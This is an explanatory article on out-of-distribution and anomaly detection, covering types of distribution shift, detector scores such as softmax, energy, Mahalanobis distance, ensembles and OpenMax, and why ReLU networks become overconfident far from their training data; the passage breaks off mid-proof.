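# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection: how a learned model can notice that it is failing

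## What a learned model takes for granted

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that looks for inputs unlike a model's training data, so that a person or a safer procedure can intervene before anyone relies on the model's answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, though statisticians had already been studying anomalies and outliers for decades.

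A program trained on labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs must answer "cat" or "dog" even when it is given a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even answer with great confidence if the airplane has a feature that separated the cats from the dogs in training.

The confidence comes from the last step of the computation. A neural network classifier produces one raw number per category (a logit), and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the sum of the results. If the airplane yields a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives 95% for "cat". Logits of −4 and −7 would also give 95%, because the result depends only on the difference between them. The probabilities always sum to one across the listed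 categories, so none is left for "neither". The 95% therefore means only that if the image shows a cat or a dog, it is probably a cat.

The network has no third answer because the theory behind its training doesn't require one. That theory treats the training data as pairs of an input X and a label Y, all drawn from one joint distribution P(X, Y). Training adjusts the network until it makes few errors on the sample. This should carry over to later inputs if they come from the same distribution, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). If the distribution contains only cats and dogs, an airplane has probability zero, so the network's output on airplanes doesn't affect its training error.

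### How the world departs from the training data

A joint distribution can change in several ways, all of which can occur in a skin clinic. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used photographs that medical assistants took with ordinary digital cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Their classifier identifies 26 common skin conditions.

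Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the clinic might buy dermatoscopes, which magnify and light the skin, or begin seeing older patients. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) treat new equipment and new patients as separate problems. They argue that a well-fitted model can work on new patients without correction, but only if its training data covered the range of patients it will now be used on.

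**Label shift** changes how common each label is, P(Y), but not how each condition looks, P(X|Y). When the classifier moves to a skin cancer clinic, melanoma looks the same but is far more common. Suppose a certain appearance is ten times as likely among melanomas as among other cases. A photograph with that appearance has about a 17% chance of showing melanoma where melanoma makes up 2% of cases, and about a 71% chance where it makes up 20%. A classifier built for the 2% rate will still output 17% at the 20% rate until someone corrects it.

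With **concept shift**, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes. Dermatologists might redraw the boundary between two of the 26 conditions, so that the same photograph now gets a different label. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than relabelling data. The relation can also change without a formal redefinition. Even one person's style of marking up scans drifts over time, according to *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024).

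**Semantic shift** is the airplane's case: inputs arrive from categories the model has no label for. The 26 conditions in the skin classifier cover around 80% of cases in the collection. The rest belong to a long tail of rarer conditions, 199 of them in the data that Roy and colleagues used, some with a single patient. Left to itself, the classifier will give every one of those patients the name of a disease they do not have. (Some authors, Yang and colleagues among them, also call this "label shift", which invites confusion.)

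A single real event can fit more than one of these categories. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* uses COVID-19 to illustrate concept shift, since certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray that once meant bacterial pneumonia might be labeled differently after 2020. COVID-19 was also a semantic shift for any classifier that had no label for it.

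Hospitals were already using predictive models when the pandemic began. One was the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses complained of too many. The software had no way of reporting that its patients had changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the patients who remained after elective surgery was cancelled were sicker on average.

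Official fault reporting is poorly suited to catching such changes, because a device can work exactly as built even when the population it is used on has changed. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts reports about medical devices into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that neither covariate shift nor concept shift fits the usual idea of a malfunction.

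### What the detectors take in and what they report

Several research communities work on the problem under different names. The table gives the usual meanings.

| Task | Takes in | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | One input, usually with a classifier trained on ID data | Familiar or unfamiliar; familiar inputs keep the classifier's label |
| Open-set recognition | One input | One of the known categories, or "unknown" |
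| Anomaly detection | One input, with a prior definition of normal | Normal or abnormal, with no category |
| Novelty detection | One input, with examples of one or more known categories | Known or new; new inputs often go on to further study |
| Shift testing | A batch or stream of inputs, with ID data for comparison | Whether the distribution has changed |

For most classifiers, OOD detection and open-set recognition are the same task. Yang and colleagues trace much of the difference to how researchers set up their tests. Open-set recognition tests usually split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD detection tests add a second dataset that has no categories in common with the first. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one class, so a detector of things that are not hotdogs doesn't need to tell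 one kind of hotdog from another. The distinctions between these tasks have since blurred. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to models that learn from images and text together, and identifies OOD detection and anomaly detection as the demanding problems that remain.

Shift testing is less closely related, because it can find a change that no single input shows. When melanoma goes from 2% to 20% of cases, each photograph still shows an ordinary case of a condition on the list, so a detector that looks at one photograph at a time can't find the change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) stresses that knowing only that something has changed is of limited use, because the right correction depends on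 which kind of shift has occurred.

### Three questions that people run together

The airplane comes from a different distribution than the training data, its true label is not on the model's list, and the model's prediction is wrong. These three conditions always occur together when a category is missing, because the training distribution never contained it and every label the model can choose is false. In other cases, an input can meet some of these conditions but not others.

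Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They brightened the test images in steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. At factor four, the classifier still correctly labelled a badly bleached image of a cat, even though the brightening had moved it outside the training distribution. The same classifier mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog, which came from the training distribution. Cats and frogs are both among the ten categories.

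It is hard to say where on that scale of brightness the images become OOD, and Guérin and colleagues doubt that the question has an objective answer. Images have so many dimensions that even ordinary test images fall outside the region that the training images span, so only the training images are indisputably ID.

The difference between the questions matters for safety. Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID input, and measured what share of the classifier's errors it would stop. In 18 tests with new categories, the median share was below 93%. The remaining errors were mistakes on familiar images, like the frog. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, the perfect detector stopped an even smaller share and also rejected many correct answers. They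 conclude that researchers should evaluate a detector by the errors it catches.

That seems right where errors are the only concern, but the first question still has some value. In high-risk work such as medical imaging, Yang and colleagues note, an operator may want the model to decline any input that departs from its training data, and a correct answer on a bleached image may be partly luck. Engineers of safety-critical systems also check whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They treat this check as separate from both OOD detection and the detection of wrong predictions, because a landing can meet every specified condition and still produce an image unlike the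 training data.

### Why Bayesian updating does not raise the alarm

A Bayesian learner can also fail to notice the airplane, even though it reasons properly about uncertainty. It starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales so that the total is one. Like softmax, this rescaling only redistributes probability within the set, so none can go to a hypothesis outside it.

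Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and 100 flips give 90 heads. The odds now favour the 60% hypothesis by more than a hundred trillion to one. The learner is therefore almost certain that the 60% hypothesis is true, even though such a coin would give 90 or more heads in 100 flips only about twice in a hundred billion attempts.

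*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) gives the general result. Suppose hypothesis θ predicts the data worse than the true process does by d(θ), measured in log-probability per observation, and d* is the smallest shortfall among the hypotheses. After n observations, the probability of θ is roughly proportional to its prior times exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)). For the coin, the shortfall is 0.23 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.55 for the 40% one. Only the difference, 0.32 per flip, enters the formula. The 0.23 by which even the better hypothesis falls short drops out, although that is the number that would show the model is failing.

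Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its possible settings matches the process that generates the data. Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is misspecified, and that the harm to a given conclusion ranges from none to severe. The learner cannot determine the extent of that harm by updating.

More data will not help either, because more flips only make the learner surer of 60%. Li and colleagues make a similar point about epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right, which some researchers use to detect OOD inputs. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs it would vanish, even though the model could still encounter OOD inputs such as airplanes.

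A "none of the above" hypothesis is hard to add, because updating requires a probability for every observation under every hypothesis, and "something else" makes no specific predictions. Someone has to choose those probabilities arbitrarily, and Gelman and Shalizi warn that the choice substantially affects all the other probabilities. A more ambitious approach is to make the set of hypotheses so large that the truth must be in it, a condition known as realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the best-known attempt, an idealised agent called AIXI that weighs every computable environment, and objects that such an agent has to be far bigger than the world it is learning about, which is impossible for an agent that is part of that world.

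The cat-and-dog classifier has a problem that economists call unawareness. An agent that is merely uncertain about an outcome can conceive of it but does not know whether it will happen, whereas an outcome the agent is unaware of is not "present to mind" at all, as *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) puts it. A missing category is like an unforeseen outcome because it is not among the options to which the classifier assigns probability. The frog is closer to overconfidence, a mistake about something the model does include among its options.

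Rejecting a whole set of hypotheses takes a check from outside the updating. Some economists have written down rules for when an agent should drop its model. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look like the simulations. If the model is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, repeated simulations of 100 flips would almost never produce 90 heads. Seeing 90 heads in the real data would therefore be a reason to distrust the model, even without a better one available.

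### Score, threshold and alarm

OOD detectors work similarly. Each computes a score for how unfamiliar an input or a stream of data looks. One simple score rises as the classifier's highest softmax probability falls. Somebody sets a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

Researchers compare detectors by running them on inputs whose origin they know. Suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of cats and dogs. Nineteen get the scores 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, and an oddly lit dog gets 60. Five photographs of airplanes get 15, 31, 65, 70 and 80.

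The first common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Here there are 100 ways to pair an airplane with a pet. The airplane at 15 ranks above 7 of the pets, the one at 31 ranks above 15, and the other three rank above all 20. The airplane therefore ranks higher in 82 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.82.

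FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ID inputs pass. (FPR stands for "false positive rate", where accepting an input as familiar counts as a positive result.) Any threshold from 38 to just under 60 lets 19 of the 20 pets through. At a threshold of 40, the airplanes at 15 and 31 also pass, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%. The detector looks respectable on the first measure but rather poor on FPR95, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

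Both measures score the detector by where an input came from, regardless of how the classifier labels it. Flagging the oddly lit dog counts as a false alarm even if the classifier would have labeled it a cat.

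## Scoring a single input

Someone who wants a working classifier to flag unfamiliar inputs can start with the outputs it already produces. Other scores need stored training data, extra networks or further training, so people usually try them later. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) similarly groups methods by where the score comes from, and separates scores that work on a trained network from those that require more training.

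### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The usual first choice is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it picks. If p(k | x) is the softmax probability of category k for input x, the score is

S(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k | x).

Many papers reverse the sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The operator has nothing to store except a threshold.

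Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of landscapes, rooms and other scenes. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. They also fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which labelled the noise with an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. The score was therefore useful for ranking noise against digits, even though the classifier was far too confident about the noise. The score did much worse on unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. When a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles was given text from weblogs, the AUROC was only 0.61. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,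 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the score as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but two other scores keep it. If fₖ(x) is the logit for category k, they are

maximum logit: S(x) = −maxₖ fₖ(x)

energy: E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

The energy is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Both scores take one line of code and, like the softmax score, need only a threshold. The table compares them on three sets of logits from a three-category classifier. The last column gives a newer quantity, the average gap between the highest logit and the others.

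| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 2, 2 | 0.9999 | 12 | −12.0 | 10 |
| 2, −8, −8 | 0.9999 | 2 | −2.0 | 10 |
| 12, 12, 2 | 0.50 | 12 | −12.7 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same softmax confidence, but the second has far weaker evidence for its top category. Its energy is higher by 10, so an energy threshold of −7 would flag the second row and pass the first. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

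The third row is an input that could belong to either of two similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. Its softmax confidence is only 50%, so a detector based on softmax would probably flag it even though the classifier has seen many dogs of both breeds. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum logit to avoid this problem in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. On CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are fairly distinct, the change made almost no difference. With a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs. On photographs of new kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The maximum logit also works when an image can have several labels at once, where the classifier may not have a softmax.

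The energy is close to the negative of the maximum logit when one logit is much larger than the rest, and lower when several are high. Liu and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with the energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and the AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

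Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because each step raises the logit of the correct label. This does tend to happen, but the training loss does not guarantee it. Adding 10 to every logit for an input lowers its energy by 10 but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore its loss, unchanged. Scores that use the level of the logits assume that familiar inputs produce stronger evidence for some known category than unfamiliar ones do, which is often true in practice.

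The average gap does not depend on the level. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes it after observing that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average logits, but that unfamiliar inputs have a lower peak and higher values elsewhere. The gap cannot separate the first two rows of the table, which differ only in level, but such pairs should be rare if the paper's observation holds. The paper also proves that the gap beats a softmax score when the logits are divided by a constant (the temperature) greater than 2(K − 1), where K is the number of categories. The proof doesn't cover ordinary softmax, which uses a temperature of one.

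### Distances between features

A network computes its logits from its features, the numbers output by its second-to-last layer. Features describe the input in terms that were useful in training. The final layer reduces this longer list of numbers to one logit per category, so an input could have unusual features and still get ordinary logits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features lie from those of each known category. They run the training images through the finished network and average the features of each category c to get a centre, μ_c. They then compute one covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the centres and which features vary together. For a new input with features z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the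 nearest centre:

S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance by how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 5 units from the centre along the first feature is half a standard deviation away and scores 0.5² = 0.25, while an input 5 units away along the second is five standard deviations away and scores 5² = 25.

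This score assumes that each category's features form a Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in many dimensions) and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that under this assumption, the category probabilities would take exactly the form that softmax computes. But many other arrangements of features are also compatible with softmax, so using softmax doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be.

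In one of their tests, a CIFAR-10 network received photographs of house numbers. FPR95 was 68% with the softmax score, 45% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, and 4% with the Mahalanobis distance plus two additions. The first addition alters each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest centre, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. The second computes distances at several layers and combines them with weights fitted on validation data. Most of the improvement over softmax came from these additions, but they also give the operator more settings to choose.

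Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian assumption directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the features of each category failed a standard statistical test of it. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds:

1. Run every training image through the network and rescale its feature vector to length one.
2. Store all of these vectors.
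3. Compute the rescaled vector of the new input and its distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest as the score.

Using the k-th neighbour rather than the first keeps one odd training image from making every input near it look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The threshold can be set using only ID data.

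The nearest-neighbour score takes much more memory than the Mahalanobis score. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, it stores 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For ten categories, the Mahalanobis score stores ten centres and one matrix, which take about one megabyte. Search time is less of a problem, because approximate search software can find neighbours among billions of vectors in milliseconds.

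On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five sets of unfamiliar images was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was still better on three of the five sets, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9%, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours. On photographs of places, its FPR95 was 84%, compared with 48% for nearest neighbours. An operator who does not know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect might reasonably prefer nearest neighbours because its performance varied less between sets.

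Both methods assume that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data in feature space. Whether this holds depends as much on the features as on the distance measure. Sun and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly without the rescaling. When they trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same category together and pushes different categories apart, the average FPR95 fell from 29% to 11%.

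### Disagreement among several networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks, each trained from different random initial weights, with the examples in a different order. They train each network on all the data. The common alternative of training each on a random sample drawn with replacement made their results worse; such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. To classify an input, they average the five networks' probabilities.

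An average of 60% cat and 40% dog can arise in two very different ways. All five networks may say 60%, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. Or three may be 99% sure of a cat while two are 99% sure of a dog. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, can separate the two cases. For probabilities p it is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when one category has all the probability and one bit when two categories have half each. With M networks, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

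H(average of the p_m) = average of the H(p_m) + remainder.

The first part is the uncertainty in each network's own prediction. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself and would remain even if we knew the right model. The rest measures disagreement between the networks and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Five networks' probability of "cat" | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
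|---|---|---|---|
| 60% from all five | 0.97 bits | 0.97 | 0 |
| 99% from three, 1% from two | 0.97 bits | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The epistemic part is the natural score for detecting OOD inputs, since it would flag the second case but not the blurred photograph. When the networks predict a number instead of a category, each can output a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction then splits in the same way, into the average of the variances and the variance of the means.

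This method assumes that networks trained on the same data will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Different random starting points are supposed to make the networks differ. The operator has to store five networks and run all of them on every input. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs several times while randomly switching off parts of it, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles matched or beat it.

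They also contrast ensembles with Bayesian averaging, which ends up favouring a single hypothesis, as in the coin example. An ensemble weights every member equally, so it should do better when none of them is true. The five networks may still all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to measure.

### Open-space risk and OpenMax

Work on open-set recognition began from a different complaint, that classifiers apply their labels to too wide a range of inputs. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, consider a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. It labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", including a raccoon that falls there, however far the input is from any dog in the training data.

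They call the region far from all known examples open space. A classifier's open-space risk for the label "dog" is

R_O = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog"),

where both volumes lie inside a ball large enough to hold all the dogs in the training data and the open space in question. If the label covers a volume of 100 and only 5 of that is near real dogs, the risk is 0.95. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as choosing the classifier that minimises R_O plus a constant times its error on the training data. A classifier that rejects everything has no open-space risk but makes many errors, and one that accepts everything on its side of the boundary has the opposite problem.

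The definition does not specify what counts as "far" or in which space to measure distance, and Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. Their own method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two count as dogs. That helps, but the slab between two parallel planes is still infinite, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out.

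They also propose a number for how open a task is, based on how many categories appear in training, in testing and among those to be recognised:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training / (testing + recognised)).

The skin classifier has 26 conditions on its list and may encounter 199 rarer ones, so its openness is 1 − √(52/251), or about 54%. The formula only counts categories, so it doesn't reflect how common the rare conditions are or how closely they resemble the known ones.

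*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied the idea to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a calculation that includes an "unknown" option and uses the whole list of logits as a description of the input. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark usually raises the logits for other sharks and whales too. An artificial image designed to be labeled "hammerhead" may raise that logit but leave the others abnormally low.

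After training, the operator prepares each category j as follows:

1. Take the training images of the category that the network classified correctly, and average their lists of logits. The result is the category's mean vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean vector, and keep only the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to those distances. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, suggests this family of curves for the tail. The fitted curve is F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j), where τ_j, λ_j and κ_j set its position, scale and shape. It gives the estimated probability that an input at distance d does not belong to the category.

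For a new input, OpenMax then adjusts the logits:

4. Rank the categories by logit and take the top ten. For the category ranked i, compute the weight w = 1 − ((10 − i)/10) × F_j(d), where d is the distance from the input's logits to that category's mean vector.
5. Multiply each of the ten logits by its weight. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the logit for "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a set minimum.

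Suppose a network with 1,000 categories gives "hammerhead" a logit of 12 and every other category a logit of zero. Softmax turns the 12 into a probability of 99%. If the logits are so far from the hammerhead mean that F is 0.9, the weight is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The hammerhead logit drops to 2.28 and the other 9.72 goes to "unknown", which then has a probability of about 94%. If F were 0.1, "hammerhead" would have a logit of 10.92 and a probability of 98%.

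Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 artificial ones made to fool a network. At the best thresholds, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with a threshold, a gain of about four percentage points. The operator stores one mean vector and three Weibull parameters per category, and needs some examples of unknown inputs to choose the number of distances, the number of top categories and the minimum probability. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022), a later variant, models the logits directly and so needs neither mean vectors nor distances.

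OpenMax assumes that each known category has a characteristic pattern of logits and that inputs from unknown categories don't fit that pattern. Bendale and Boult prove that their method limits open-space risk, but their proof uses distance between lists of logits, so an unfamiliar shark whose logits resemble a hammerhead's will still be classified as a hammerhead. They report that OpenMax tends to miss unknown categories that are close variants of known ones.

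### Training on outliers

All the methods so far hope that ordinary training has left some trace of unfamiliarity for a score to pick up. Outlier exposure trains the network to produce one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a large collection of images that belong to none of the known categories and teach the classifier to be undecided about them. The loss is

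L = average of −log p(y | x) over the training data + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′) over the outliers.

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct label y gets a high probability. The second term, where x′ is an outlier and K is the number of categories, is smallest when every category gets the same probability, 1/K. With natural logarithms, an airplane that gets 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog" contributes 1.52, and one that gets 50% for each contributes 0.69. The constant λ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, choosing it so that accuracy on the known categories hardly changed.

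The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a collection of 80 million small images from the web, excluding any that were also in CIFAR. Ten more passes of training raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 0.89 to 0.98. None of the outlier sets used for training appeared in the tests. A classifier of house numbers trained on outliers from the same web collection also got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs, so the improvement extended well beyond the kinds of images it had seen.

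Detection depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the look of the noise and detected new unfamiliar images no better than before. Photographs from a large and varied collection worked much better. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless applies simple transformations to training images to create examples on the edge of the training distribution, which saves the work of collecting outliers by hand.

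Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the energy score. Their loss adds a penalty when a training image has energy above one limit, and another when an outlier has energy below a second, higher limit. On CIFAR-10, this loss reduced the average FPR95 from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure with the softmax score.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the energy in this version depends only on the probability that an input came from the training data rather than from the outliers. It would therefore rank inputs exactly as a binary classifier trained to distinguish the two would. This version assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will look more like the chosen outliers than like the training data. Nothing extra has to be stored after training, but someone has to guess in advance what unfamiliar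 inputs will look like.

### A model of the inputs

A detector can also work without the classifier by learning what ordinary inputs look like. This idea predates deep networks. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied neural networks that monitored oil flow in pipelines carrying a mixture of fluids. Companies hesitated to use such networks because nobody could show that they would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop treated novel inputs as a major source of errors and examined how an input's novelty related to the reliability of the network's output.

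The procedure is to fit a probability density p(x) to the training inputs and use

S(x) = −log p(x),

so that inputs in sparsely populated regions get high scores. Suppose a pressure sensor normally gives readings around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, following a bell curve. A reading of 51 scores 1.7 and a reading of 60 scores 14.1. In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a mixture of several bell curves to medical recordings of patients in a normal state, in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They used it to pick out epileptic seizures. The operator stores the density model, and the method needs no labels.

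Images require a much larger model, usually another neural network, because they have thousands of dimensions. The method depends on the model assigning low density to unfamiliar inputs, which it does not do reliably for photographs. A related method trains a network to compress and rebuild inputs, and uses the rebuilding error as the score. It assumes that the network can rebuild only inputs like those it was trained on. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report that this method works well on brain scans and in inspecting products for faults, where normal images are much alike, but less well on varied scenes such as streets.

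A density model of the inputs also contains no information about the task, so it cannot identify where the network will predict badly. Guérin and colleagues demonstrated this problem with their bleached cat and unaltered frog.

### Scores that include the prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) try to close that gap in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*. They work on scientific prediction, where a network might take the current state of a fluid and output its state a moment later. There are no categories here, so the softmax and logit scores don't apply. Their score is the negative logarithm of the joint probability density of the input and the network's own prediction for it, y_pred:

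S(x) = −log p(x, y_pred) = −log p(x) − log p(y_pred | x).

The first part is the density score from the previous family. The second is high when the prediction is implausible for that input, given the input–output pairs in the training data. An ordinary input can therefore be flagged if the network's prediction for it is implausible.

To estimate the joint density, they train a separate diffusion model on the pairs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data through many small changes. Given a new input, the steps are:

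1. Run the prediction network to get y_pred.
2. Join x and y_pred and use the diffusion model in reverse, following the pair back to a point in the noise.
3. Compute the log-density of that point under the noise distribution, which is a known Gaussian.
4. Correct for how much the path expanded or compressed the space around it. The result is log p(x, y_pred).
5. Raise the alarm if this log-density is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of familiar examples.

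If the log-densities of familiar inputs followed a bell curve, this cut-off would flag about 7% of them. Raonić and colleagues set it with 32 examples. With only four, the detector became too strict and flagged many more test inputs.

In their first experiment, the network predicted how waves spread across a surface. They trained it on a narrow range of starting conditions and tested it on a wider one. The prediction error rose as the joint density fell, and the same diffusion model showed this pattern for four different network designs. They also report a strong relation between density and error in fluid flow, humidity forecasts from satellite data and the outlining of brain tumours. The operator must train and store a second large model and run it for many steps to score each input.

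Raonić and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit on the error. The limit rises as the joint density falls, but they call the derivation heuristic. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data still holds. Under concept shift, the correct output for a familiar input may change while the network still gives the old one. The score stays low because the input and the old output form an ordinary training pair.

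## Why the scores miss unfamiliar inputs

Each score assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce some detectable sign, such as weaker logits, distant features or low density. Even a well-trained network may produce no such sign, for several reasons.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built as ReLU networks, a very common type, become more confident rather than less as inputs move away from everything in their training data.

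A ReLU network applies max(0, t) to the values between its layers, keeping positive values and setting negative ones to zero. While the same units stay positive, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. A finite network has finitely many patterns of zero and positive units, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

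Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it in a straight line away from the origin:

1. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Beyond some value of α, it stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the logit of category k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V.
3. The gap between the logits of categories k and j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). It grows without limit unless the two slopes, v_k · x and v_j · x, are equal.
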